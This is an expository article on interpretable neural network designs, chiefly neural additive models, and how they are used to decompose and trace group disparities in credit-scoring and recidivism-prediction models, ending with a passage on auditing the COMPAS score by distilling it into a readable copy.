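# Interpretable neural network architectures and their use in tracing bias to parts of a model

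## What makes a neural network interpretable, and what it means to trace bias to a part of it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Neural networks score loan applicants, label photographs and produce text. Nobody can tell by inspecting most of them why a given input led to a given output. Interpretable neural network architectures reduce this problem by making the network compute its output from quantities that people can understand, such as one curve per input variable or one score per named concept.

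Interpretable architectures may help researchers find which part of a model is responsible for a bias. Researchers can tell whether a model treats men and women differently by comparing its decisions, but tracing the difference to a part of the model requires examining how it works inside.

### From inputs to a score

Consider a small network that estimates whether a loan applicant will default. Its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are numbers, such as the age of the applicant's oldest credit account and the count of debts in collection. A node in the network's middle, or "hidden", layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a curved function such as tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1:

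h = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output node then takes a weighted sum of all the hidden values:

z = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c

The result z is the logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logit equals the log-odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 therefore means 50%, and a logit of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit past cases as well as possible. Larger networks stack many such layers.

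Every weight can be inspected, but the weights do not explain a decision. Suppose a node computes tanh(2x₁ + 3x₂). If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the node's value from 0 to 0.96. If x₂ is 3, the node's value is already close to its maximum of 1, and the same rise in x₁ changes almost nothing. The weight on x₁ is 2 in both cases, so its effect depends on the other input. In *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, a presentation for the credit-scoring company FICO, Nalborski (2025) shows how quickly the number of cases grows with more inputs. If each weighted input can fall into three regions of the tanh curve, a node with two inputs has 3² = 9 possible states, which a person can label one by one, but a node with six inputs has 3⁶ = 729. Small weights are not safe to ignore either, because later layers can amplify their effects (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive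 Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*).

### Explaining afterwards and building it in

One response is to leave the network unchanged and use a separate method to explain it after training. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which gives each input an importance value for one particular prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and Singh (2016) proposed LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour near one prediction.

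The other response is to change the network to make it interpretable, though no definition of an interpretable model is generally accepted. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a function is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, would reach the same result. By this definition, interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the user. It is also very hard to verify directly, because 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A narrower definition is enough for tracing bias, in which a network is interpretable by design if the computation that produces its output includes quantities that a person can read. A component is any separable part of a model, such as one input's sub-network or one concept. Its contribution is the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score for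 one prediction.

The best-known case for interpretability by design comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even an explanation that matched every output would not establish how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation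 can use race even where the original uses only age and criminal history.

Rudin also called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results, and so correct the data, brought large gains. Rudin suggested a mandate against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

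*Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review, relays one objection, that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, including opaque algorithms. *No silver bullet* raises another, that supposedly interpretable models need explaining too. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that it is much harder to determine whether a black box is fair to racial or gender groups than to do so for an interpretable model. This seems too strong for detecting unequal outcomes, since counting decisions by group works equally well on both. If interpretable models have an advantage, it is in finding the source of the unequal outcomes.

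### The main designs

Ji and colleagues sort interpretable networks into five families by the form of explanation built into them. The "attribution" family includes both additive networks, where an input's contribution depends only on its own value, and self-attributing networks, where each input gets a coefficient that can change with all the other inputs. Another family, which builds networks out of learned curves and equations, has been particularly successful at recovering physical laws.

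| Design | How it forms the score | What it makes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | One sub-network per input; the score is the sum of their outputs | A curve for each input (its shape function) |
| Concept-based | One stage scores named concepts; a second stage predicts from those scores | Each concept's score and its weight in the prediction |
| Prototype-based | Measures similarity to learned examples and adds up the weighted similarities | The examples, and how closely the input resembles each |
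| Rule-based | Combines conditions through logical operations or a tree | The conditions that led to the output |
| Self-attributing | Multiplies each input by a coefficient computed for that case, then adds | A coefficient for each input, valid for that case |

None of these designs is fully interpretable. In a concept-based image classifier, users may be able to see that "wing colour" scored 0.9 and how much that score counted towards the prediction, but the ordinary network that computed the score from the pixels is opaque. A concept's score can also carry information beyond what its name covers, a problem known as leakage. Many self-attributing networks use attention, which assigns each input a share of a fixed total, but Ji and colleagues cite several studies in which those shares did not match the inputs' actual importance.

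### Measuring a group disparity

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or nationality, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A group disparity is a measured difference in a model's scores, decisions or errors between groups that differ in a protected attribute. Suppose a lender tests its model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows who repaid.

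| Borrowers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky, defaulted | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged as risky, repaid | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 10 | 5 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 40 | 70 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags, which is 50% in group A (50 of 100) and 25% in group B (25 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid that the model flagged, which is 33% in group A (20 of 60) and 12.5% in group B (10 of 80). The false discovery rate is the share of flags that were mistaken, which is 40% in both groups (20 of 50 and 10 of 25). The model treats group A much worse by the first two measures but treats the groups equally by the third. Because the measures can conflict when default rates differ, as they do here, any claim to have traced "the bias" to a component has to name the measure.

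Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs may not remove a disparity, because other inputs may be proxies. A proxy is an input or concept that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a postcode is a proxy for race.

### Where bias originates

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use two invented cases to show why "biased data" is too coarse a diagnosis. In the first, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. The training data had too few women, so collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. In the second, a colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rarely rates women as suitable job candidates. Nothing changes, because the model learned from skewed human ratings and the new ratings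 have the same skew.

Their notation separates four points where bias can enter. A sampling step s picks the people in the dataset. A step r turns their real characteristics into recorded inputs, and a step t turns their real outcomes into recorded labels, the answers that the model learns to predict. Training then produces a function f̂ from recorded inputs to recorded labels. Correcting bias at one of these points leaves the other three unchanged.

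Labels usually introduce bias when they record a proxy for the thing of interest. Models of crime, for example, typically learn from arrests, and the same conduct leads to more arrests in minority neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. A sample can introduce bias by including too few examples from some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China, and classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Inputs can be less accurate for one group, as when doctors miss diagnoses more often in women, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that a relevant variable may be missing altogether. A model may also learn something unsuitable from accurate records. HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes, differs across ethnic groups in complex ways, so a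 single formula for everyone can fit the largest group and misjudge the rest. A later version of the framework, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies, adds "learning bias" for modelling choices that amplify gaps in performance.

Bias is harder to trace to one source when the data accurately record an unequal society. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and it can enter through labels and inputs at once, even when sampling and measurement are perfect.

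### Carrying a disparity without causing it

In an additive model the arithmetic of blame is simple. The logit is a constant plus one term per input, z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so the gap between two groups' average logits is

mean z(A) − mean z(B) = [mean f₁(A) − mean f₁(B)] + [mean f₂(A) − mean f₂(B)] + …

The constant cancels, and each input accounts for an exact share of the gap. If the gap is 0.8, debts in collection might account for 0.5, account age for 0.2 and income for 0.1. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) derives a comparable split for models in general using Shapley values, the game theory concept that also underlies SHAP.

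A share of 0.5 identifies where the disparity enters the score, but not what caused it. In a recidivism model, the term for prior arrests may account for most of a racial gap, but if the gap comes from where police patrol, the term only reproduces a fault in the arrest records. People can still easily read a model's curves as causal. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents a neural additive model, warns in its ethics statement of a known case in which a model's pattern could lead someone to claim that asthma is good for pneumonia patients. The pattern was an artefact of the dataset.

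The shares also depend on which model training happens to produce. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of additive model on the same Florida records of defendants. None was a neural network, but they share the additive form. Models of similar accuracy differed on the effect of race, with one showing no effect and another a strong one. The researchers attribute this to overlap between inputs. A training method that prefers few inputs can leave race unused and capture the same pattern through correlated inputs such as postcode, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

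Deleting a protected attribute does not reliably help the group concerned, either. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from a model of income in US census data, prediction error rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Removing race from the Florida model raised the error for Asian defendants by 6%, but that figure is uncertain because the data included only 31 of them.

Averages can also hide differences in how components combine. Suppose each of two components contributes +1 half the time and −1 half the time in both groups. In group A they always agree, so half the people score +2 and half score −2. In group B they always disagree, so everybody scores 0. A cut-off at 1 selects half of group A and nobody from group B, although each component alone behaves identically in the two groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves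 more generally that equal contributions from each component across groups neither guarantee equal predictions nor follow from them.

### Credit scoring, the main commercial use

Lenders have a practical reason to want interpretable networks. Nalborski notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Europe's data protection regulation require creditors to give refused applicants an explanation, and that the industry aims for no more than three or four reasons per score. Complex models make this difficult, a concern that Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) raise for financial regulators in *Managing explanations*.

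Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Equifax (2018), a credit bureau, announced a patent for NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring that it said was already on the market. An Equifax executive told iTnews that the Equifax One Score, a consumer score, uses the technology. According to Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), the network is "fully explainable" because it obeys monotonic restrictions, meaning that the score can move in only one direction as an input rises. Rudin classes such models as "lightly constrained". The restriction fixes the direction of each input's effect but reveals little about its size. FICO has proposed a different design, in which each hidden node has very few inputs, for direct use in loan origination decisions.

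FICO's *Fighting Bias*, a company blog post, turns that design into a procedure for tracing bias. Each hidden node has at most two inputs. An analyst compares each node's values across groups and, where they differ, prohibits any node from combining that pair of inputs, retrains the network and checks again. When no node differs, FICO calls the model unbiased, but the two-component example above shows that decisions can still differ between groups when every node passes. In FICO's test on census data, the network dropped race and sex although both were available, which the company takes as a sign that the design avoids learning bias. Chang and colleagues' results on the same dataset give reason to doubt this. Their additive model with few inputs also showed little effect of race or sex, yet its error was 19% higher than the fuller model's for the smallest racial category, compared with 5%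 higher overall. FICO concedes that its method guarantees nothing when the data are very heavily skewed.

In the United States, the legal pressure to look for group disparities in lending has eased. An amendment to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed the "effects test", or disparate impact, with effect from 21 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

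### Four questions for any claim of traced bias

1. What can a person read? A curve over an input in ordinary units tells a loan officer more than a numbered internal feature does. The answer depends on the reader as well as the design.
2. Are the contributions exact? A term that the model itself adds into its logit is exact. A value that a separate method estimates is an approximation, and some designs also leave a residual, a share of the prediction that no named component accounts for.
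3. Does changing the blamed component remove the disparity? This is the intervention test: change or remove the component, and measure whether the disparity changes as its contribution predicts. In the example above, fixing the debts-in-collection term at one value for everybody should cut the gap in average logits from 0.8 to 0.3. With the other weights frozen, an additive model passes automatically. Retraining is a harder test, because correlated inputs can take over the pattern, and so is new data, where the inputs may relate to one another differently.
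4. Where does the opaque part begin? In an additive network it lies inside the sub-networks, and each curve displays everything its sub-network does. In a concept-based network it comes before the first readable quantity. If the network that detects "wing colour", or "smiling", errs more often for one group, the readable stage receives a wrong score and handles it correctly, and nothing in that stage gives the error away.

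## Recidivism prediction with one small network per input

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues gave each input its own small neural network and based each prediction on the sum of the networks' outputs. One of their models predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. Race is one of the inputs, so plotting the output of its network shows how much a defendant's race adds to the predicted risk. They proposed correcting the model by removing that network after training. How much bias this removes depends on how much the other networks have also learned.

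### One curve per input

A neural additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a person with these inputs, and β is a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability of a yes, and g converts it to log-odds, so the right-hand side is the logit. Each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. Statisticians have fitted models of this form, known as generalized additive models, since the 1980s, first with smooth curves and later with decision trees. In the neural version, each shape function is a network with one input and one output.

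To score a defendant, the model feeds age to the age network, the number of prior offences to the priors network and so on. Each network returns one number, and the model adds these numbers to β. Training adjusts all the networks together, so each curve describes what its input adds when the others are already in the sum. Each network has hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 nodes and about 6,400 adjustable numbers. An analyst doesn't have to read those numbers to see what the network does, because it has only one input and a plot can show its output for every value of that input.

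Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, but real records often contain jumps. In hospital data that the researchers used to predict deaths in intensive care, risk dropped sharply where a measure of lung function equalled 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. To help networks learn such jumps, Agarwal and colleagues introduced "exp-centered" (ExU) units, which compute

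h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

where w and b are learned and f is the node's curved function. An ordinary node multiplies its input by w itself, so a steep slope needs a very large weight. In an ExU unit, a weight of 4 already gives a slope of about 55, and a weight of 5 gives 148. The researchers tried both kinds on artificial data with 100 evenly spaced input values, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a yes. A network with 1,024 ordinary nodes learned a fairly smooth line, while one with 1,024 ExU units followed the jumps. ExU units fit noise just as readily and need strong restraints during training. For the recidivism data, the researchers ended up using ordinary nodes.

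The height of each curve is arbitrary, because adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from β changes no prediction. Agarwal and colleagues fix the height by subtracting each curve's average over the training data and adjusting β to compensate. Positive contributions then raise the risk above the baseline and negative ones lower it, and an analyst can set any curve to zero without changing the average logit.

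They also train many copies of the model, 100 for the recidivism plots, and overlay their curves as thin lines. The lines spread apart where the copies differ. Pink bars behind them are darker where there are more training cases, so a reader can see which parts of a curve are based on only a few people.

### Accuracy, then and now

The version of the paper published in 2021 compared the design with five others.

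| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | FICO scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Additive model made of boosted trees | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
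| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper describes its AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, but its fraud figure fits the ranking definition. The additive network nearly matched the unrestricted one on the two yes-or-no tasks, but its error on house prices was 14% higher.

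Additive networks are much less accurate than ordinary networks where inputs work in combination. In *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2022) found that an additive network explained 69% of the variation in bicycle rentals, compared with 93% for an ordinary network and 95% for boosted trees. On loan applications, it did slightly better than both. Additive networks have since become one type in a larger family of models, and in 2026 the choice among them still depends mostly on the data. In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) compared logistic regression with a neural network on eight credit datasets. Their AUCs were within 0.02 of each other on six of the datasets, so elaborate curves could help only a little there.

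### The Broward County records

In 2016 ProPublica released records of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, as part of its investigation of the COMPAS score. The records include each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history, current charge and COMPAS score, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, used a version with 7,214 defendants, about 45% of whom reoffended. Chang and colleagues used a version with 6,172 defendants, 81% of them men. It includes 3,175 Black, 2,103 white, 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants.

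Researchers have used what they often call "the COMPAS dataset" for two different tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained their model to predict who would reoffend, so it shows patterns in the county's records but not how the commercial COMPAS score works or whether that score uses race. Only a model trained to predict COMPAS's own ratings can be used to audit the score. Kim and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant low risk or a higher risk. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) apparently did the same, since it lists reoffending among the inputs.

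The additive network predicted reoffending with an AUC of 0.737, close to what other methods achieve on these records. Chang and colleagues got 0.745 from unrestricted boosted trees and 0.727 from logistic regression.

### The race curve and its deletion

In the trained network, being Black contributed more to the predicted risk than being white or Asian. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the model, and perhaps the data, may be racially biased. The part of the curve for Asian defendants deserves little weight if it is based on data from about 31 people.

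A second version of the model treats men and women as separate tasks. Each input has several sub-networks, and the model learns one weighted sum of their outputs for men and another for women. There is still a single curve per input for each sex. The new race curve for men looked much like the original. For women, being Black contributed less than it did for men, and being white or Hispanic contributed more. Whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

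The original model could not have shown this because an additive model has one race curve for everybody, and that curve mostly describes men, who make up 81% of the data. The two-task version was barely more accurate for women (an AUC of 0.723 versus 0.716, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across test splits), so the women's curves are best treated as tentative evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest removing the bias by keeping race in the model during training and setting its curve to zero afterwards, because leaving race out of training allows correlated inputs to take over its effect. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that belonging to group A adds 0.50 to the true score. Postcode has no effect, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city. A model trained with both inputs can learn a difference of 0.50 between the groups from race and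 a flat curve for postcode. Setting the race curve to zero then removes the entire gap between the groups.

A model trained without race can do no better than give each area its average score. Group A makes up 80% of the north, so northerners score 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, and everyone else scores 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. Group A then averages 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34, and group B averages 0.16. A gap of 0.18 survives, carried entirely by an input with no effect of its own. Members of group B who live in the north also get a higher score because of their neighbours. (The arithmetic is exact for a model fitted to the scores by least squares and approximate for log-odds.)

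Deleting the race curve after training also lets the analyst see the race effect before removing it, and the finished model no longer needs race as an input. But deletion removes only the effect that training assigned to that curve. If group A has more recorded prior offences, the priors curve still raises its predicted risk, whether those records reflect conduct or policing.

Agarwal and colleagues did not report how much of the disparity their deletion would remove, but Kim and colleagues did so for their model of the COMPAS rating. They used the disparate-impact ratio, which equals 1 when two groups receive an outcome equally often. Removing everything connected to race raised the ratio for African American defendants compared with defendants overall from 0.349 to 0.524, about a quarter of the way to equality, and lowered the AUC from 0.832 to 0.817. The remaining inputs account for the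 rest of the disparity.

### Splitting the gap exactly

Because the gap in average logits splits exactly into one share per input, an analyst can calculate how much of it a curve accounts for before deleting the curve. The share of input i is its average contribution in group A minus its average contribution in group B:

D_i = E[f_i(x_i) | group A] − E[f_i(x_i) | group B]

Take a model with three inputs and two groups of equal size, before anyone has centred the curves.

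| Input | Average in group A | Average in group B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Age | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Centring subtracts the priors curve's average over both groups, 0.70, from the curve and adds it to β. The group averages become 0.20 and −0.20, and their difference is still 0.40. In general, centring replaces f_i with f_i − c_i, which lowers both groups' averages by the same constant c_i and leaves their difference unchanged. The shares therefore do not depend on where each curve's zero is set.

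An input's share of the gap between groups depends on its curve and on how each group is distributed along it. Suppose the centred priors curve is −0.6 for people with no prior offences, 0 for those with one to three, and 0.8 for those with four or more. In group A, 20% have none, 40% have one to three and 40% have four or more. In group B, the proportions are 60%, 20% and 20%. People without priors account for −0.6 × (0.20 − 0.60) = 0.24 of the gap, and those with four or more account for 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.16. More than half of the priors share therefore comes from the 0.6 reduction for having no priors, which a smaller proportion of group A receives. If race is an input, everyone in a group has the same value, so its share is the difference between the race curve's values for the two groups.

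The split stops being exact once a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose that everyone in group A has a logit of 0.20 and everyone in group B has −0.30, with the same three shares, and that a court flags everyone above 0, which means all of group A and nobody in group B. Removing the 0.40 that comes from prior offences takes group A to −0.20, and the court flags nobody, so prior offences account for the whole difference in decisions instead of 80% of it. Removing age and postcode together changes no decisions. If the court moves the cut-off to −0.25, group A stays above it when the analyst removes any single input, but removing all three clears everyone. To measure a component's effect on decisions, the analyst has to rerun the model without it and count the decisions that change.

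Shares can also have opposite signs. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, derive the same kind of split for any network whose last step is a weighted sum. They apply it separately to people with and without the condition that the model is looking for, so that a real difference in disease rates does not count as a disparity. To measure how much the shares offset each other, they use a cancellation ratio:

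C = 1 − |sum of the shares| / sum of the shares' absolute values

In the example above, all the shares are positive, so C is 0. If age contributed −0.35 instead of 0.05, the gap would shrink to 0.10 and C would be 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875. Comparing average scores would then show only a small difference between the groups, even though the model treats them very differently on two inputs.

This kind of cancellation seems to be common. Özbulak and colleagues trained classifiers of skin lesions and of glaucoma with standard penalties for unequal outputs, and the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83. When they also penalised the individual shares, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.46, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on sick and on healthy people) changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Their split is exact, but its components are numbered internal features that nobody can interpret.

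### Equally accurate models with different race curves

An exact split of a gap describes one trained model, and another model with the same accuracy may divide the gap quite differently. Chang and colleagues found that models of the Florida records disagreed about the effect of race, and the models were too close in accuracy to show which was right. A boosted-tree model with almost no race effect had an AUC of 0.745, and a smooth-curve model with a strong race effect had 0.743, while results varied by about 0.015 between runs. The smooth-curve model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while a third model of similar accuracy showed no such effect.

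When inputs overlap, models with identical predictions can divide a gap between those inputs differently. If postcode revealed race completely, an analyst could add any amount to the race curve for group A and subtract the same amount from the postcode curve at group A's postcodes without changing any prediction. Race might account for 0.45 of a 0.50-point gap and postcode for 0.05 in one model, while postcode accounts for all 0.50 in another. Both splits would be exact. Deleting the race curve would nearly close the gap in the first model but leave it unchanged in the second.

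Statisticians call this overlap between curves concurvity. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* proves that, with enough data, a simplified additive network recovers an input's true curve, up to a constant, if that input is independent of all the others. Age, race and prior offences are not independent in criminal records, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

Chang and colleagues recommend methods that spread an effect over many inputs, because these are more likely to make a race effect visible. But according to *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), earlier work found that methods that keep more inputs are more prone to concurvity. The 2023 paper proposes penalizing concurvity during training, without limiting the number of inputs.

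Agarwal and colleagues switch off whole sub-networks at random during training. This encourages the model to spread an effect over correlated inputs instead of arbitrarily putting all of it in one curve. It also works against their plan to delete the curve for race, since any part of race's effect that spreads to other curves will remain after the deletion. They switched off only 5% of sub-networks at a time on the recidivism data, so the damage may have been small.

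The 100 overlaid curves do not settle the matter either, because all the copies were trained by the same method and share its tendencies. Chang and colleagues showed how strong such tendencies are. They kept real patient records but replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a known additive model. Each method tended to recover the known model best when that model was of the same kind. Tree-based models showed sudden jumps in risk at certain blood pressures even where the true curve was smooth. None of the methods tested was a neural network, but there is little reason to expect networks to be exempt. Anyone who wants to report race's share of a gap should probably train several kinds of additive model and give the range of estimates.

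### Misdemeanours above felonies

Readable curves can at least show when a model has learned something unacceptable. Chen and Zhang left out race, sex and the COMPAS score and trained a plain additive network on age and criminal history, with juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours as separate inputs. The model gave much more weight to misdemeanours, even though felonies are more serious.

They then trained a monotonic version by adding two penalties to the training objective. One applies wherever predicted risk falls as the number of offences rises. The other applies wherever an additional misdemeanour adds more risk than an additional felony at the same count. They increased the penalties and retrained until the violations disappeared. The monotonic model was about as accurate as the plain one, with an error rate of 33.4% compared with 34.0%.

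The likely cause is a shortage of data, since most defendants had no juvenile charges and very few had more than one. Chen and Zhang also ran a simulation in which one kind of event truly mattered more than another. They drew 1,000 samples of 10,000 cases each, and the averages violated the true order in 69% of the samples.

Chen and Zhang would impose the order even if the data clearly contradicted it, because they consider it unfair to punish the lesser crime more. The corrected curves therefore partly reflect a decision about fairness and are not a finding about who reoffends. The correction can also change which input appears responsible for a gap between groups. If two groups differ in recorded misdemeanours but hardly in felonies, moving weight from the misdemeanour curve to the felony curve shrinks the gap, even though race was never an input.

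### Interactions and neural remainders

A purely additive model cannot represent an effect of race that differs by sex, or an effect of age that depends on prior offences. One extension adds a term for each pair of inputs. In the network of Kim and colleagues, each sub-network returns a list of numbers, r_i, instead of a single number. To obtain the contribution of a pair, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes a weighted sum of the products. It does not need to go through the pairs one at a time, because

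sum over all pairs of r_i r_j = ½ [(Σ r_i)² − Σ r_i²]

Subtracting the squares also removes terms in which an input interacts with itself. An earlier design kept these terms. In a model of medical costs, it gave "smoker" a large positive contribution and "smoker squared" a negative one, which makes the effect of smoking unclear.

Including pairs raised the share of variation explained from 69% to 93% for bicycle rentals and from 78% to 88% for medical costs, but brought no gain on the loan applications. Pairs also greatly increase the number of plots. The loan dataset has 23 inputs and therefore 253 pairs, and allowing combinations of three would add 1,771 more terms. Single curves also become less trustworthy. In the loan model, a better external risk rating contributed positively by itself, but its pair term was negative for applicants with few instalment loans outstanding.

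The group gap still splits exactly into one share per pair, but a share for "race and age" belongs to neither input alone. A pair term can also contain part of one input's own effect. For example, if the term is x₁ × x₂ and x₂ averages 2, it behaves on average like 2x₁. Kim and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in holding that their terms need no further separation because each input has only one list of numbers.

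Medina-Olivares and colleagues take the opposite approach in findr, their model for credit risk. They keep a simple readable part and let an ordinary network handle the rest:

logit = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p + r(z)

Here r is the network's output, and its inputs z may be the same as the readable inputs. Without a further rule, a linear effect could be assigned to either part, and the coefficients would be arbitrary. To prevent this, findr removes from the network's internal features, during training, everything that a weighted sum of the readable inputs could reproduce. The two parts are then uncorrelated, so the variation in the logit can be split between them without overlap.

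| Dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, findr | Readable share of variation | Decisions that differ without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.589 | 0.597 | 98% | 0.5% |
| South German Credit | 0.818 | 0.823 | 96% | 3.0% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 75% | 0.0% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 0.722 | 0.774 | 53% | 8.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 40% | 3.4% |

The readable share is lowest on the two datasets where the network improves accuracy most. The last column is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that the lender rejects applicants whose risk of default exceeds 50%. Only 4% of the UK applicants defaulted, so hardly anyone comes near that threshold with or without the network. The researchers also moved each input in the direction that raises risk according to its coefficient, and counted how often the full model's score fell instead. For the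 worst input, the score fell in 43% of the UK cases and 47% of the Taiwanese ones.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes close to a test of tracing, because they created the disparity themselves. They shifted one input, x₁, so that the average logit was 1.0 higher in one of two groups, and added another 0.2 directly to that group's risk. They then trained findr with an increasingly heavy penalty on differences between the groups' scores. When the true relationship was linear, the coefficient of x₁ shrank towards zero and the others changed relatively little, so x₁ could be identified from the readable part. When the relationship included curves and interactions, the coefficient of x₁ again changed most, but the readable part accounted for only about half of the variation. Under the heaviest penalty they reported, one input's coefficient had the wrong sign in 42%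 of cases, the highest rate for any input.

When a gap between two groups is divided into contributions, the network's remainder r contributes E[r | group A] − E[r | group B]. This contribution is exact, but it can't be interpreted. If group membership is one of the readable inputs, the remainder must be uncorrelated with it, so the remainder's average is the same in both groups on the data used to separate it from the rest of the model. The whole gap in average logits then appears in the coefficients. To do this, a lender would have to include the protected attribute in training, and the remainder could still treat individuals within each group differently.

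## Auditing a secret risk score with a readable copy

Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS as they can the additive networks above, because its owner, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret, including from the defendants COMPAS scores. An auditor may have only records of people's characteristics, their scores and what they did afterwards. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) proposed training an additive model to reproduce such scores, so that the auditor can read the model's curves instead of the secret formula. Those curves describe the copy, however, and researchers disagree about how much they reveal about COMPAS, especially on race.

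### Two models trained on the same records

The method trains two models. One is the copy, which learns to predict the secret score by minimising the average squared error

(1/T) Σ (S(xᵗ) − Ŝ(xᵗ))²

where S(xᵗ) is the score that person t received, Ŝ(xᵗ) is the copy's estimate and T is the number of people. The other is an outcome model, which learns to predict what actually happened, such as whether the person reoffended. Both use the same people, the same inputs and the same additive form, with optional terms for pairs. Tan and colleagues built the curves from small decision trees, but neural additive models could do the same job.

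For each input, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve from the copy's. If the copy adds 0.5 for three prior offences and the outcome model adds 0.3, the secret score appears to add 0.2 more risk than the records support. The two models must be on the same scale, so Tan and colleagues first check whether the score rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. COMPAS passed this check, but a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting was nearly flat up to 350 and then bent sharply upwards. When a score fails the check, they transform it with a rising curve before training the copy.

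To rule out chance differences, they retrain both models on many random splits of the data and compute a 95% confidence interval:

difference ± 1.96 √(Var(copy) + Var(outcome) − 2 Cov(copy, outcome))

The covariance term is needed because both models learn from the same random samples, so their curves partly vary together. Each interval applies to a single value of the input, so an auditor who checks a whole curve should expect an occasional false alarm.

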